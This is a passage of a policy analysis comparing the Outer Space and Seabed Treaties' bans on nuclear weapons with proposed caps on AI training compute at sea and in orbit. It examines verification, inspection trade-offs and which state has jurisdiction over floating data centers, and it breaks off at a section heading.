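Welsh had the better account of what an orbit is, but the treaty's text gives the administration some support. Article IV prohibits stationing weapons in space "in any other manner", which suggests that placing them in orbit is itself a way of stationing them. The Space Review attributes the decision more to diplomacy than to the wording. Johnson needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to him. The Soviet Union deployed the system in 1968, according to *The FOBS of War* in Air & Space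 Forces Magazine, and retired it in the 1980s without ever putting a warhead in orbit.

Keeny also noticed that the same Soviet vehicle could clearly make several orbits. The administration had not worked out what the United States would say if it did and nobody had evidence of a warhead on board. He advised his colleagues to play down the distinction between full and fractional orbits until they had an answer.

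### The suspected Russian weapon

That problem came back in February 2024, when a leak from Congress revealed American intelligence about a Russian nuclear weapon for destroying satellites. The Strategist's *A nuclear sword of Damocles in orbit* quotes a White House statement that the weapon would be based in space and violate the treaty. The Jerusalem Post's *Russia plans to launch nuclear-armed satellite within year, German media say* notes that Russia denied it was developing one.

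One object of American suspicion was Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometers up. American officials connected it to the development of a nuclear weapon but did not allege that it carried one. Russia said that the satellite was testing how instruments withstood radiation. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, replied in May 2024 that the orbit had more radiation than most satellites encounter, but not enough for the accelerated testing that Russia described. In April 2025 Reuters reported that tracking companies had seen the satellite apparently tumbling out of control, although later observations by one of them suggested that it had stabilized.

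If the American account is right, Cosmos 2553 has broken no rule, because under the reading the United States adopted in 1967, a state may test every part of an orbital weapon except the nuclear part. The United States and Japan tried to close this gap in April 2024 with a draft Security Council resolution that reaffirmed Article IV and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen of the council's 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that a resolution should cover all kinds of weapons in space, but an amendment it proposed with China to do this did not get enough votes.

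The warnings have since become more specific. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the British newspaper The Times that Russia was thinking about putting a weapon in orbit that would threaten all satellites in low Earth orbit (Washington Examiner, *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns*, 2026). In November a report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency described the weapon as still in development (David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026).

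Three days after David's article, German news organizations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite named Sputnik-S before the end of the year. The satellite had supposedly sat fully built near Moscow for several years and could be in orbit within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, found that the news organizations had not preserved the exact wording of the original warnings. They wrote in some places that Russia "could" launch the satellite and in others that it apparently planned to, so readers cannot tell how confident the analysts were.

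Cook (2026) writes in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* that the Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded and that German officials would not confirm them. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist in Russian nuclear forces, said in Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (2026) that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

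Outsiders cannot use the treaty to settle this disagreement. A finished bomb in a warehouse near Moscow does not violate Article IV, which applies only once the weapon is in space, and no other party may inspect the satellite before launch or afterward. Cardellini Leipertz (2025), in *The Verification Gap in the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, traces the difficulty to the treaty's design, which prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit but provides no way to check whether states comply.

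In May 2026, three research organizations brought together officials and outside experts in Geneva to look for ways to verify the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Most thought it unrealistic to reopen the treaty, and few considered a formal verification protocol feasible, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). An arrangement for sharing tracking data had the most support, although tracking shows only where a satellite is, not what it carries. To check what satellites carry, the participants considered inspections at launch sites and radiation detectors on other satellites.

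### A forbidden object or a forbidden use

These proposals have a reasonable chance of working because Article IV bans a physical object. An inspector who found a nuclear weapon on a satellite would not need to know what its owner intended. In June 1967, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon was considering nuclear-armed satellites to shoot down missiles. The State Department concluded internally that month that these satellites would violate the treaty despite their defensive purpose, partly because nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon in orbit from an offensive one.

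The uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon also emits radiation that the owner cannot switch off. Shielding and distance make this radiation harder to measure, and some lawful satellites carry nuclear power sources that emit radiation too. But several of the experts in Geneva thought that suitable instruments could distinguish a reactor from a bomb.

A satellite that is training a model has no such telltale property, and neither would a server in Antarctica. An inspection before launch could determine whether a satellite carried a warhead, but it would show only what an onboard computer was capable of doing. The operator could send the computer a new program by radio an hour after it reached orbit.

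Governments could instead ban the hardware, in the style of Article IV, and have inspectors count chips at the launch site. But the first Starmind design has enough power for about 90 H100s, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per satellite would outlaw the whole constellation, including satellites that never trained anything. Article IV did not require either superpower to give up a comparable industry. If the limit covered only training, the satellites would be allowed, but inspectors would again depend on records of past computation.

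A limit on training would also need a careful definition of a training run. Under McNamara's "full orbit" reading, a weapon could escape the ban by stopping just short of a complete orbit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could similarly stop at nine-tenths of that, move the partly trained model to another satellite and call the rest of the training a new run, unless the rule counted all the computation that had gone into the model.

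## How did the Seabed Treaty ban weapons on the ocean floor?

The Seabed Treaty and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty both ban physical objects, but only the Seabed Treaty sets out what a state may do when it finds something suspicious. The procedure can lead to an inspection only if the object's owner agrees or cannot be identified.

### From two drafts to one

In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly set up a seabed committee that December, and a disarmament conference in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, took up the military questions. The two governments began far apart, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses of the seabed more than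 12 miles from a coast. Its proposal would have let any party inspect any installation there if it granted the same right in return. The United States refused, partly because it considered submarine-detection systems fixed to the ocean floor essential to its defense.

American officials disagreed about what to offer instead. Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1969), he told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda that appeared negotiable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty, arguing that the United States might someday need missiles on the seabed and that a ban would favor the Soviet Union, which had more land for its missiles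 and less access to the deep ocean.

If there had to be a treaty, the chiefs wanted no inspection clause. They argued that the hard part of checking would be finding a hidden device, and that a right to inspect would not help with that. The United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviet Union seemed to have little or nothing there. A right to inspect might therefore pressure the United States to reveal where its equipment was and what it did. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, supported the chiefs but acknowledged that this reversed a long-held view that every arms-control agreement should provide for inspection. Keeny and Halperin, in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, pointed out the awkward result that the United States would be asking for less inspection than the Russians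 were prepared to accept.

The American draft of May 1969 mostly followed the chiefs' wording. It covered only fixed weapons and launchers and exempted a coastal strip three miles wide.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | All military uses | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their fixed launchers | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities specifically designed for them |
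| Exempt coastal zone | 12 miles | 3 miles | 12 miles |
| Checks | Inspection of all installations, if reciprocal | Observation | Observation, then inspection by agreement |

In August the Soviet Union gave up its demand for complete demilitarization but insisted on a 12-mile limit. The Pentagon was reluctant to concede that number early because, in separate talks on the law of the sea, it would accept a 12-mile territorial sea only in return for free passage through straits. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, replied that a three-mile limit appeared impossible to negotiate and that most American allies preferred 12. The United States accepted 12 miles in September, and the two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October 1969.

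### What smaller states wanted

The other governments in Geneva had not taken part in these bargains, and many disliked the verification provisions. Coastal states feared that foreign ships would use verification as an excuse to explore their continental shelves, the submerged edges of the continents, where they owned the resources. Smaller states doubted that they could check anything at great depth. India's delegate asked how a state could use its right to verify if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let anyone into its installations.

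James Leonard, the American delegate, had said at the previous meeting that forcing entry into a pressurized structure on the seabed would be dangerous, expensive and unnecessary. Ships could already come close to an installation under the freedom of the high seas. He argued that a militarily useful set of nuclear installations would require a great deal of visible engineering work, and that an observer could recognize the installations' purpose from outside.

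Canada proposed a more detailed verification procedure, with inspection as a last resort and help through the UN secretary-general. The co-chairmen adopted most of it over three revisions. The State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva* contains the April 1970 draft, which provided for consultation, inspection by agreement and referral to the UN Security Council. The final text also lets states verify compliance through UN procedures, lists the coastal state among those entitled to take part, and requires a state whose doubts persist to notify all other parties.

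The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and came into force on 18 May 1972.

### What the parties may not put on the seabed

The treaty's text, reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and the ground beneath it. It also bans structures, launchers and other facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". A nuclear missile silo on the seabed would therefore break the treaty even if it never held a missile, whereas the Outer Space Treaty lets a state put an empty nuclear-weapon carrier in orbit.

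The United States added the word "specifically" in September 1969. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), Leonard explained when he presented the joint draft that research stations and commercial installations would remain lawful unless they were specifically designed for the banned weapons. But a launcher designed for nuclear missiles, he said, would still be banned even if it could also fire conventional ones. Lord Chalfont, the British delegate, asked whether this meant that the treaty banned any installation capable of firing both. The final text does not mention capability, so the answer depends on what the builder designed an installation to do, which may be hard to prove from outside.

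The treaty left much military activity lawful. It does not restrict conventional weapons such as ordinary mines, or the listening systems that the United States wanted to protect. Leonard said that submarines counted as ships and could even rest on the bottom with nuclear missiles aboard. The State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) told American diplomats to say, if asked, that the exemption for submarines did not cover vehicles that could move only in contact with the bottom. The treaty also allows nuclear reactors, so a state could use one to power an undersea data center.

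Sweden's delegate warned that a partial ban might seem to legitimize everything it left out. Article V addresses this concern only by committing the parties to keep negotiating on further measures. Canada declared that the treaty gave no state a right to place other weapons on the seabed.

### The 12-mile line

Under Article II, the ban begins 12 nautical miles from the coast, measured from the baselines in a 1958 convention on the territorial sea, which generally follow the low-water line. American negotiators worried about how baselines would be drawn because the Soviet Union claimed large bodies of water, such as the White Sea, as internal waters. If a state could draw its own baseline across the mouth of a sea, the ban would start 12 nautical miles beyond that line.

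Many states then claimed a territorial sea of only three miles, which left a gap between their territory and the treaty's line. A foreign power could have put nuclear weapons in that gap, so Article I bans everyone except the coastal state from placing them there. This ban does not apply beneath territorial waters, where a state could also let an ally install weapons. The State Department had wanted to keep that option for NATO, according to its *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State* (1969).

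The Chinese undersea data centers off Hainan and Shanghai are in the coastal zone that the treaty exempts, so extending the treaty to computers would not cover them unless the parties also changed the zone's boundary.

### How a suspicion becomes a complaint

Article III lets each party observe other parties' activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere with them. The Joint Chiefs thought international law already allowed a state to photograph a device, X-ray it and measure its emissions, but not to take it apart. A party can observe with its own equipment, with another party's help or through UN procedures, but no party has to lend its submersibles.

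If observation leaves reasonable doubts about compliance, the doubting state and the state responsible for the activity must consult each other. If the doubts remain, the doubting state must notify all the other parties. The states concerned must then cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include an inspection. Other parties in the region, the coastal state and any party that asks may take part. The state that began the procedure must send the other parties a report.

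The owner of an installation can stop an inspection because its duty to cooperate covers only such procedures "as may be agreed". If it refuses, the doubting state can take a serious question to the Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto any binding order to open the installation.

Different rules apply when nobody can tell by looking at an object who put it there. The state that found it must ask the parties in the region and elsewhere about it. If one of them is responsible, the two return to consultation. If the inquiries don't identify an owner, the finder may inspect the object without anyone's consent, but it must invite the parties in the region and any others that wish to cooperate.

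Several governments tried to change this balance through declarations, which appear in the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List*. Brazil said that "observation" meant only what a ship might see in the normal course of navigation. Yugoslavia wanted observers to notify the coastal state before working above its continental shelf, but the United Kingdom rejected that reading. Canada claimed the right to inspect and remove any device that another state placed on the Canadian shelf. India and Mexico also claimed the right to destroy devices on their own shelves, though Mexico's claim covered only military ones. West Germany and Australia objected that coastal states do not have the rights Mexico claimed.

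### Three reviews and no inspections

The parties reviewed the treaty in Geneva in 1977, 1983 and 1989. In its final document, the first conference concluded that the treaty had proved effective and noted that no party had found it necessary to use the complaint and verification procedures. The favorable verdict therefore rested on the absence of complaints rather than on successful inspections. The 1983 conference again called the treaty important and effective, and the 1989 conference confirmed the earlier results. The parties also agreed in 1989 not to meet again before 1996. FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty* reports that the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body's successor, decided in 1992 that further reviews were unnecessary.

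The treaty had 97 parties in June 2010, according to the same page. They include the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India (joined 1973) and China (joined 1991). France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are not on the British list, but that alone does not prove they stayed out, because states could also join through Moscow or Washington.

### A sealed cylinder, first as a weapon store

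Suppose a survey ship finds an unmarked steel cylinder the size of a bus on the seabed, 100 miles from the nearest coast. It is sealed, and a cable runs from one end. The ship's government suspects that the cylinder contains nuclear warheads.

The ship's crew may photograph the cylinder and lower a radiation detector beside it, which would have to be close because a few meters of seawater absorb most of the radiation from a warhead. The crew could also wait to see who comes to maintain the cylinder. Lord Chalfont said in 1969 that a government that left nuclear weapons on the seabed would want to guard them and visit them often.

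If the suspicion remains, the finder must ask other parties whose cylinder it is. If nobody knows, the finder may inspect it. The treaty does not specify whether that includes cutting the cylinder open, but the Joint Chiefs assumed that a right to inspect would also give a right to dismantle. The treaty also does not specify who may remove any warheads the inspectors find.

If another party says the cylinder is its own oceanographic station, the finder loses the right to inspect it and must consult that party instead. If the explanation is unconvincing, the finder can ask for an inspection, but the owner can refuse. An owner with something to hide therefore has a reason to claim the object and give it an innocent purpose, because staying silent could allow the finder to inspect it.

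If the cylinder belonged to a state outside the treaty, that state would have no duty to consult, and the right to inspect an unclaimed object would not apply once the finder knew who was responsible. The finder could still complain to the Security Council or leave the treaty on three months' notice. The Joint Chiefs had regarded withdrawal as the American response if experts detected a Soviet device but could not examine it.

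### The same cylinder as a data center

If the finder suspects that the cylinder is full of AI chips, it may still observe from outside, and might notice that the water nearby is warm or that the cable carries a lot of power. But the duty to consult arises only from doubts about compliance with the treaty, and the treaty does not restrict computers, so the owner could decline to answer. Leonard told the conference in 1969 that states would not have to disclose seabed activities consistent with the treaty's purposes.

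If nobody claimed the cylinder, a state that honestly suspected it stored weapons could open it. If the state found servers instead, it would have to report no violation. Nothing in the treaty would allow it to switch the servers off or read their data.

The parties could amend the treaty to cover computing. The joint draft of October 1969 gave every nuclear power that joined a veto over amendments, but the final text requires only a majority of the parties. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the owner of the cylinder could stay out. The amendment would also have to address companies, because the treaty places its duties on states and does not make a government responsible for what a private company puts on the seabed.

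The phrase "specifically designed for" would also cause trouble. A nuclear missile launcher has fittings that suit it to one purpose, but the owner of a dual-use server could say that it was designed to answer customers' questions. A limit on the number of chips would avoid arguments about design, but the finder would still need somebody to open the cylinder and count them, and the owner could refuse to allow that.

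Article III sets no deadlines, so an owner could gain from delay even if it eventually agreed to an inspection. With 390 H100s, it could train a model up to the proposed cap during a month of consultations, send it ashore through the cable, erase the machines and then invite the inspectors in. To hide warheads in the same time, it would have to send a ship to fetch them while the state that had found the site watched.

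## Why did states accept these bans, and do the reasons hold for computing?

Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty gives a state a sure way to see inside a suspicious object, and American officials knew this when they negotiated the treaties. The superpowers signed anyway because they expected to lose little. They had not deployed the banned weapons in those places, other weapons served the same purpose better, and the treaties allowed the equipment that both sides already used. Those reasons apply fairly well to AI training at sea and in orbit, but badly to training on land, where nearly all AI training happens.

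### Bans that came before deployment

Each of the three treaties kept nuclear weapons out of a place that had none, as FAS points out. In March 1969, President Richard Nixon told the American delegation in Geneva to seek a seabed agreement, saying that, like the treaties on Antarctica and space, it would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*.

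Senior American officials had debated the point the previous May, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that "non-armament" was usually much easier than disarmament. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed seabed systems that the Pentagon was considering, including a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom, a submersible whose midsection would stay on station, and tunnels for missiles in capsules. The Pentagon had none of these in its five-year program, so a ban would not have cancelled anything already planned.

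An early ban is easier for states to accept partly because nobody knows what it will rule out, but the military objected for the same reason. Wheeler asked his colleagues to think 20 years ahead. Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, said that with any new class of weapons, the government had to judge whether it was riskier to give up a future option or to start another part of the arms race.

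The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came before any were deployed, but after the Soviet Union had begun investing in an orbital weapon. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, dates the first Soviet program for a fractional orbital weapon to March 1961, more than two years before the UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union continued the work after accepting the resolution and later deployed the weapon. In Antarctica, the absence of weapons only partly explains why states accepted the ban, because the treaty also set aside a dispute over territory.

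### A poor place to keep a bomb

American experts had doubted the value of bombs in orbit since before the first satellite was launched. Participants at a 1949 conference held by the Rand Corporation, a government-funded research organization, concluded that atomic warheads were too heavy for the rockets of the day. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that a satellite would always be a poor choice for attacking targets on the ground. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing in its plans.

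Better rockets solved the weight problem but not the others. A bomb in orbit moves sideways at great speed, so bringing it straight down on a target would take an impractical amount of propulsion. A gradual descent over thousands of miles was feasible, but in 1962 the CIA expected orbital weapons to remain less accurate, slower to react and more vulnerable than intercontinental missiles until the end of the decade.

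Some strategists disagreed. Supporters of orbital bombs said the satellites carrying them would be hard to attack and could release them within minutes of an order. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the weapons might strengthen deterrence by making the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less sure that a surprise attack would succeed. He complained that many opponents treated a ban as a test of the superpowers' resolve to disarm instead of judging the weapon on its merits.

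The case for missiles on the seabed was even weaker. At the 1968 meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk pointed out that Soviet missiles on the ocean floor would still be aimed at American cities, and that putting American missiles there would not draw the attack away from those cities. One small experimental submarine that could reach great depths had cost $60 million, and a weapons system would cost far more. Hornig also worried that the weapons could be stolen or set off by accident.

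According to Buono, politics played a large part in the ban on orbital bombs. The American nuclear test in space in July 1962 led to protests around the world, and more than 700 British scientists appealed for open discussion of such experiments. Kennedy had promised a Moon landing and feared that more tests would endanger astronauts. The protests were mainly about testing, which states banned separately. Orbital bombs themselves raised fears of another arms race, because each side would have had to build weapons against the other's satellites and then protect its own.

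The Joint Chiefs objected in 1962 that a ban without inspections would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret. Kennedy accepted the risk but hedged against it. In August 1963, two months before the resolution, he gave top priority to an Air Force program for missiles that could destroy satellites.

### What the superpowers kept

The United States did not want a ban that would endanger its spy satellites. In 1962 the Kennedy administration began to argue that the important distinction was between peaceful and aggressive uses of space, not between civilian and military ones. By that standard, a satellite could photograph missile bases but not carry a bomb. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would demand a ban on spy satellites as well as orbiting bombs. By the summer of 1963, however, the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and had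 dropped its objections to American ones. Buono considers the end of those objections the biggest American gain from the bargain.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences similarly says that the Outer Space Treaty preserved military uses that helped stabilize deterrence, such as early warning, and closed off "unattractive avenues for military competition". On the seabed, the equipment worth protecting was the American submarine-detection network. Once the Soviet Union limited its draft treaty to weapons of mass destruction, Smith urged a quick and positive reply.

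A narrow ban was also easier to define, although its limits were not entirely clear. In 1968 the officials had to ask whether a missile submarine at anchor would count as a weapon fixed to the seabed. Rusk thought that one with a fixed anchorage might. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States would break the treaty if it accidentally lost another nuclear weapon on the ocean floor. Foster said it would not. The officials were asking which situations the ban covered, and nobody at the meeting doubted what a bomb was.

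### How much can an inspector safely see?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state will keep an arms control agreement only if cheating would probably be detected. But inspections good enough to detect cheating may also reveal the inspected state's defenses, and a rival could use that information in a war or an arms race. If this trade-off is severe, no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so no agreement is possible.

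Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. If an attempt to cheat costs almost nothing, the condition for an agreement that relies only on national intelligence reduces to

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G

Here p is the chance that a cheater succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together gain from keeping the agreement. G is what a successful cheater gains compared with its position after the agreement collapses. The left-hand side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

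As an example with invented numbers, suppose G is eight times S. If a cheater has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the other side must be able to detect about 37 percent of unfinished attempts. If that chance doubles to 10 percent, the requirement rises to about 78 percent. The required detection rate therefore depends heavily on how quickly a cheater can succeed, and in AI training a cheater can go faster by adding chips.

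When national intelligence falls short, inspectors can make cheating easier to detect. The second condition is then that they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit air forces, because factories for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. Inspectors might have settled doubts about what the factories were making, but Britain feared that they would also discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

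The three treaties fit this pattern, although Coe and Vaynman do not discuss them. Antarctic stations held few military secrets, so governments could open them to one another. American satellites and seabed equipment held many secrets. The United States could accept weak checks in orbit and on the seabed because a few hidden weapons there would have given the other side little advantage.

A state may refuse to admit inspectors even if it is not cheating. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. A government that closed its data centers to inspectors might have similarly defensive reasons. The machines used for a training run can also hold many secrets, including customers' data, military work and the finished models, which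 a visitor with enough access could copy.

Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became possible after American negotiators gave up on inspecting any site at any time. They proposed a sensor at one factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The equivalent for computing would be a device that reported how much training a cluster had done without revealing anything about the model. Both governments would have to trust the device even though the cluster's owner would have physical control of it between visits.

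The theory is less helpful in explaining when states agree. In October 1962 Soviet officials answered an American proposal to ban bombs in orbit by demanding that the United States also remove its military bases from Europe and Asia. Eleven months later their foreign minister offered to agree at once. Neither side had become much easier to inspect during those months, but they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest within a state can make agreements possible.

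### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

A second theory, from political scientists who study dual-use technology, holds that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. An agreement needs more inspection when the uses are hard to tell apart, and inspection puts more secrets at risk when the technology is widespread. Agreements should therefore be hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

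A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed intrusive inspections. Governments could tolerate these because nuclear technology is not widespread, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of industry.

Space technology was easy to limit at first and later became hard to limit. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American analysts thought they could recognize a program to put bombs in orbit. By the late 1970s armed forces and businesses used satellites for much more, and spacecraft could maneuver and dock, so a craft that could reach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans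 could not find a way to prove it harmless.

The theory somewhat understates how hard detection was in the early period. In its 1967 memos, the Pentagon was confident that it could spot a large program, but not a single armed satellite.

The theory predicts that arms control will fail for AI, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their software and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. But a compute cap would forbid large training runs for either purpose, so inspectors would not have to separate military uses from civilian ones. They would have to separate training from inference and add up the operations, which is still hard but is a narrower problem than finding out what a model is for. The evidence behind the theory also comes from complete weapons and the craft that carry them, not from components such as computer chips.

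### Orbital bombs and training runs compared

The comparison depends on which training runs a ban would cover.

| | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | Large training runs at sea and in orbit, 2026 | Large training runs on land, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing investment | American studies and Soviet rocket development | Small, but with very large plans | Nearly the whole industry |
| Civil value | None | Little so far, since land sites can do the same work | High |
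| Telling forbidden from permitted | A bomb is a distinct object | Chips are countable before launch or sinking, but training resembles inference | Chips are countable on site, but training resembles inference |
| Gain from cheating | Little from a few weapons | A model that the owner can copy without limit | The same, with more power available |

A run just above the proposed limit would use about a quarter of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1, a model now nearly two years old, so the gain from a single forbidden run is easy to overstate. Better methods might get more from the same computation, but a cheater who relied on scale would have to go far past the limit and would need a larger installation. Even so, one success could be enough, because a developer with one dangerous model can run copies of it on any suitable chips, including chips on land, while a state that put one bomb in orbit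 would still have had only one.

### A ban only at sea and in orbit

A place-based ban on computing would forbid large training runs at sea and in orbit but leave them lawful on land. Much as in the bargain of the 1960s, states would give up something they barely have and keep what they use. The ban would be easiest to agree on soon, because once thousands of data-center satellites are in orbit, states would have to give up capacity they already have.

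The obvious objection is that a ban on AI computing at sea and in orbit would be pointless. Location affected how dangerous weapons were, since a bomb on a low orbital path gave less warning than an ordinary missile and a warhead on the seabed would have been harder to guard. But a model is equally dangerous wherever the developer trains it, so if training stays legal on land, the ban would not prevent any model from being built. The ban might also become a test of resolve that takes the place of a judgment about safety, which is what Schelling disliked about the campaign against orbital bombs.

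The best reply is that location does change what inspectors can verify. Governments might later agree to count the AI chips on land and compare the total with the number that factories have produced. A country that was 10,000 chips short could then say that the missing ones were on satellites or in modules on the deep seabed, where nobody can easily count them. A ban on such clusters in both places would remove that excuse, and any cluster found at sea would be a violation whatever it was computing.

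This reply is persuasive only if two conditions hold. Governments must be counting chips on land, since otherwise the ban has no inspections to protect. The ban must also cover hardware, because satellites that lawfully ran models for customers would provide the same excuse as satellites that trained them. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar bargain in a footnote, where they note that the great powers between the wars could have banned making all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Cheating would have been easier to spot, but every economy would have lost its cars and trucks.

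A hardware ban limited to the sea and orbit would cost much less, because companies could put the servers on land instead, but it would rule out SpaceX's constellation. Governments could instead let satellites fly after inspectors had counted their chips on the ground. That would keep the inventory accurate and let the industry continue, but no one would check how the chips were used in orbit.

### A worldwide cap that reaches the sea and orbit

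A worldwide cap would forbid training above the limit at any site, including a barge or satellite. It would address the danger directly and avoid disputes over boundaries. A developer would gain no legal right to a larger run by towing its servers past the 12-mile line.

But a worldwide cap would lack most of what made the old bans acceptable. Companies have already built the data centers and depend on training for new products. Inspectors would need access to sites on land, where the risk to commercial and military secrets is greatest. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the superpowers agreed to forgo a weapon they did not much want, whereas the leading AI powers would have to stop work they consider central to their wealth and security. They would accept a cap only if they feared the results of that work more than they valued them.

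The cap would also give developers a new reason to leave land. After 1967 a government could still lawfully keep its warheads in silos, so it had little to gain from hiding one in orbit. Under a worldwide cap, a developer that wanted a larger run would have no lawful site and would look for the place hardest to inspect. At the 1968 meeting Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said that his agency would find a large deployment on the seabed but might miss a small, "sneaky" one. Rusk thought the Outer Space Treaty had a similar problem. Both men could accept that risk for nuclear weapons, but a few hundred chips in a sunken module would be enough to break the proposed cap.

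Governments could combine the two designs by capping training everywhere and adding a stricter rule for hardware at sea and in orbit, where inspections are harder. They could also agree on the stricter rule first, while they have little to give up, although it would do little for safety until the cap followed. The politics are less favorable than in Kennedy's time. In September 1962, a year before the UN resolution, the Pentagon's second-ranking official announced that the United States had no program to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, whereas in 2026 the FCC approved Starmind.

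## Which state has authority over a data center at sea?

A ban on AI hardware at sea and a worldwide cap on AI training would both need a government to enforce them at each floating or underwater facility. Which government has that authority depends on the facility's distance from the coast and on whether the law treats it as a ship or an installation.

The main rules are in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties. Its drafters had oil rigs, fishing boats and cargo ships in mind, and it does not mention computing.

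Shipbuilders are now designing facilities that will test these rules. South Korea's Samsung Heavy Industries has nearly finished the basic design of a floating data center that could have two 50-megawatt units, according to Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026). *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes other projects, from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. A 50-megawatt unit could power about 39,000 H100s, which would reach the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

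### From the shore to 24 nautical miles

Article 2 makes the coastal state sovereign over its territorial sea, including the seabed below and the air above. The state can license a data center there, inspect it and shut it down, much as it could on land.

Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial sea. Article 18 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires passage to be "continuous and expeditious", so a cluster anchored for months would not qualify. A ship that trained a model while passing through is a harder case. Under Article 21, the coastal state cannot impose its own rules on a passing ship's design or equipment unless they give effect to generally accepted international standards. But under Article 19, passage stops being innocent if the ship does something with no direct bearing on its passage. Training a model seems to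 fit, and Article 25 would then let the coastal state block the ship's passage.

The contiguous zone extends from 12 to 24 nautical miles. Article 33 lets the coastal state act there to prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws on its territory or in its territorial sea. The state could stop a boat that had smuggled chips out of port, but the article gives it no general power over computing in the zone.

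A structure that stays just beyond 12 nautical miles from shore is subject to the rules of the exclusive economic zone, although ships may pass through those waters freely. People who want to escape regulation often assume that national authority ends at 12 nautical miles. DSM Observer's *Seasteading provides an illuminating look at interpretation of law* (2020) describes this belief among seasteaders, who hope to build floating communities free of government. Two of them, Chad Elwartowski and his partner, lived in a floating home a little more than 12 nautical miles off Phuket until the Thai navy towed it away in April 2019.

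### Does computing count as an economic purpose?

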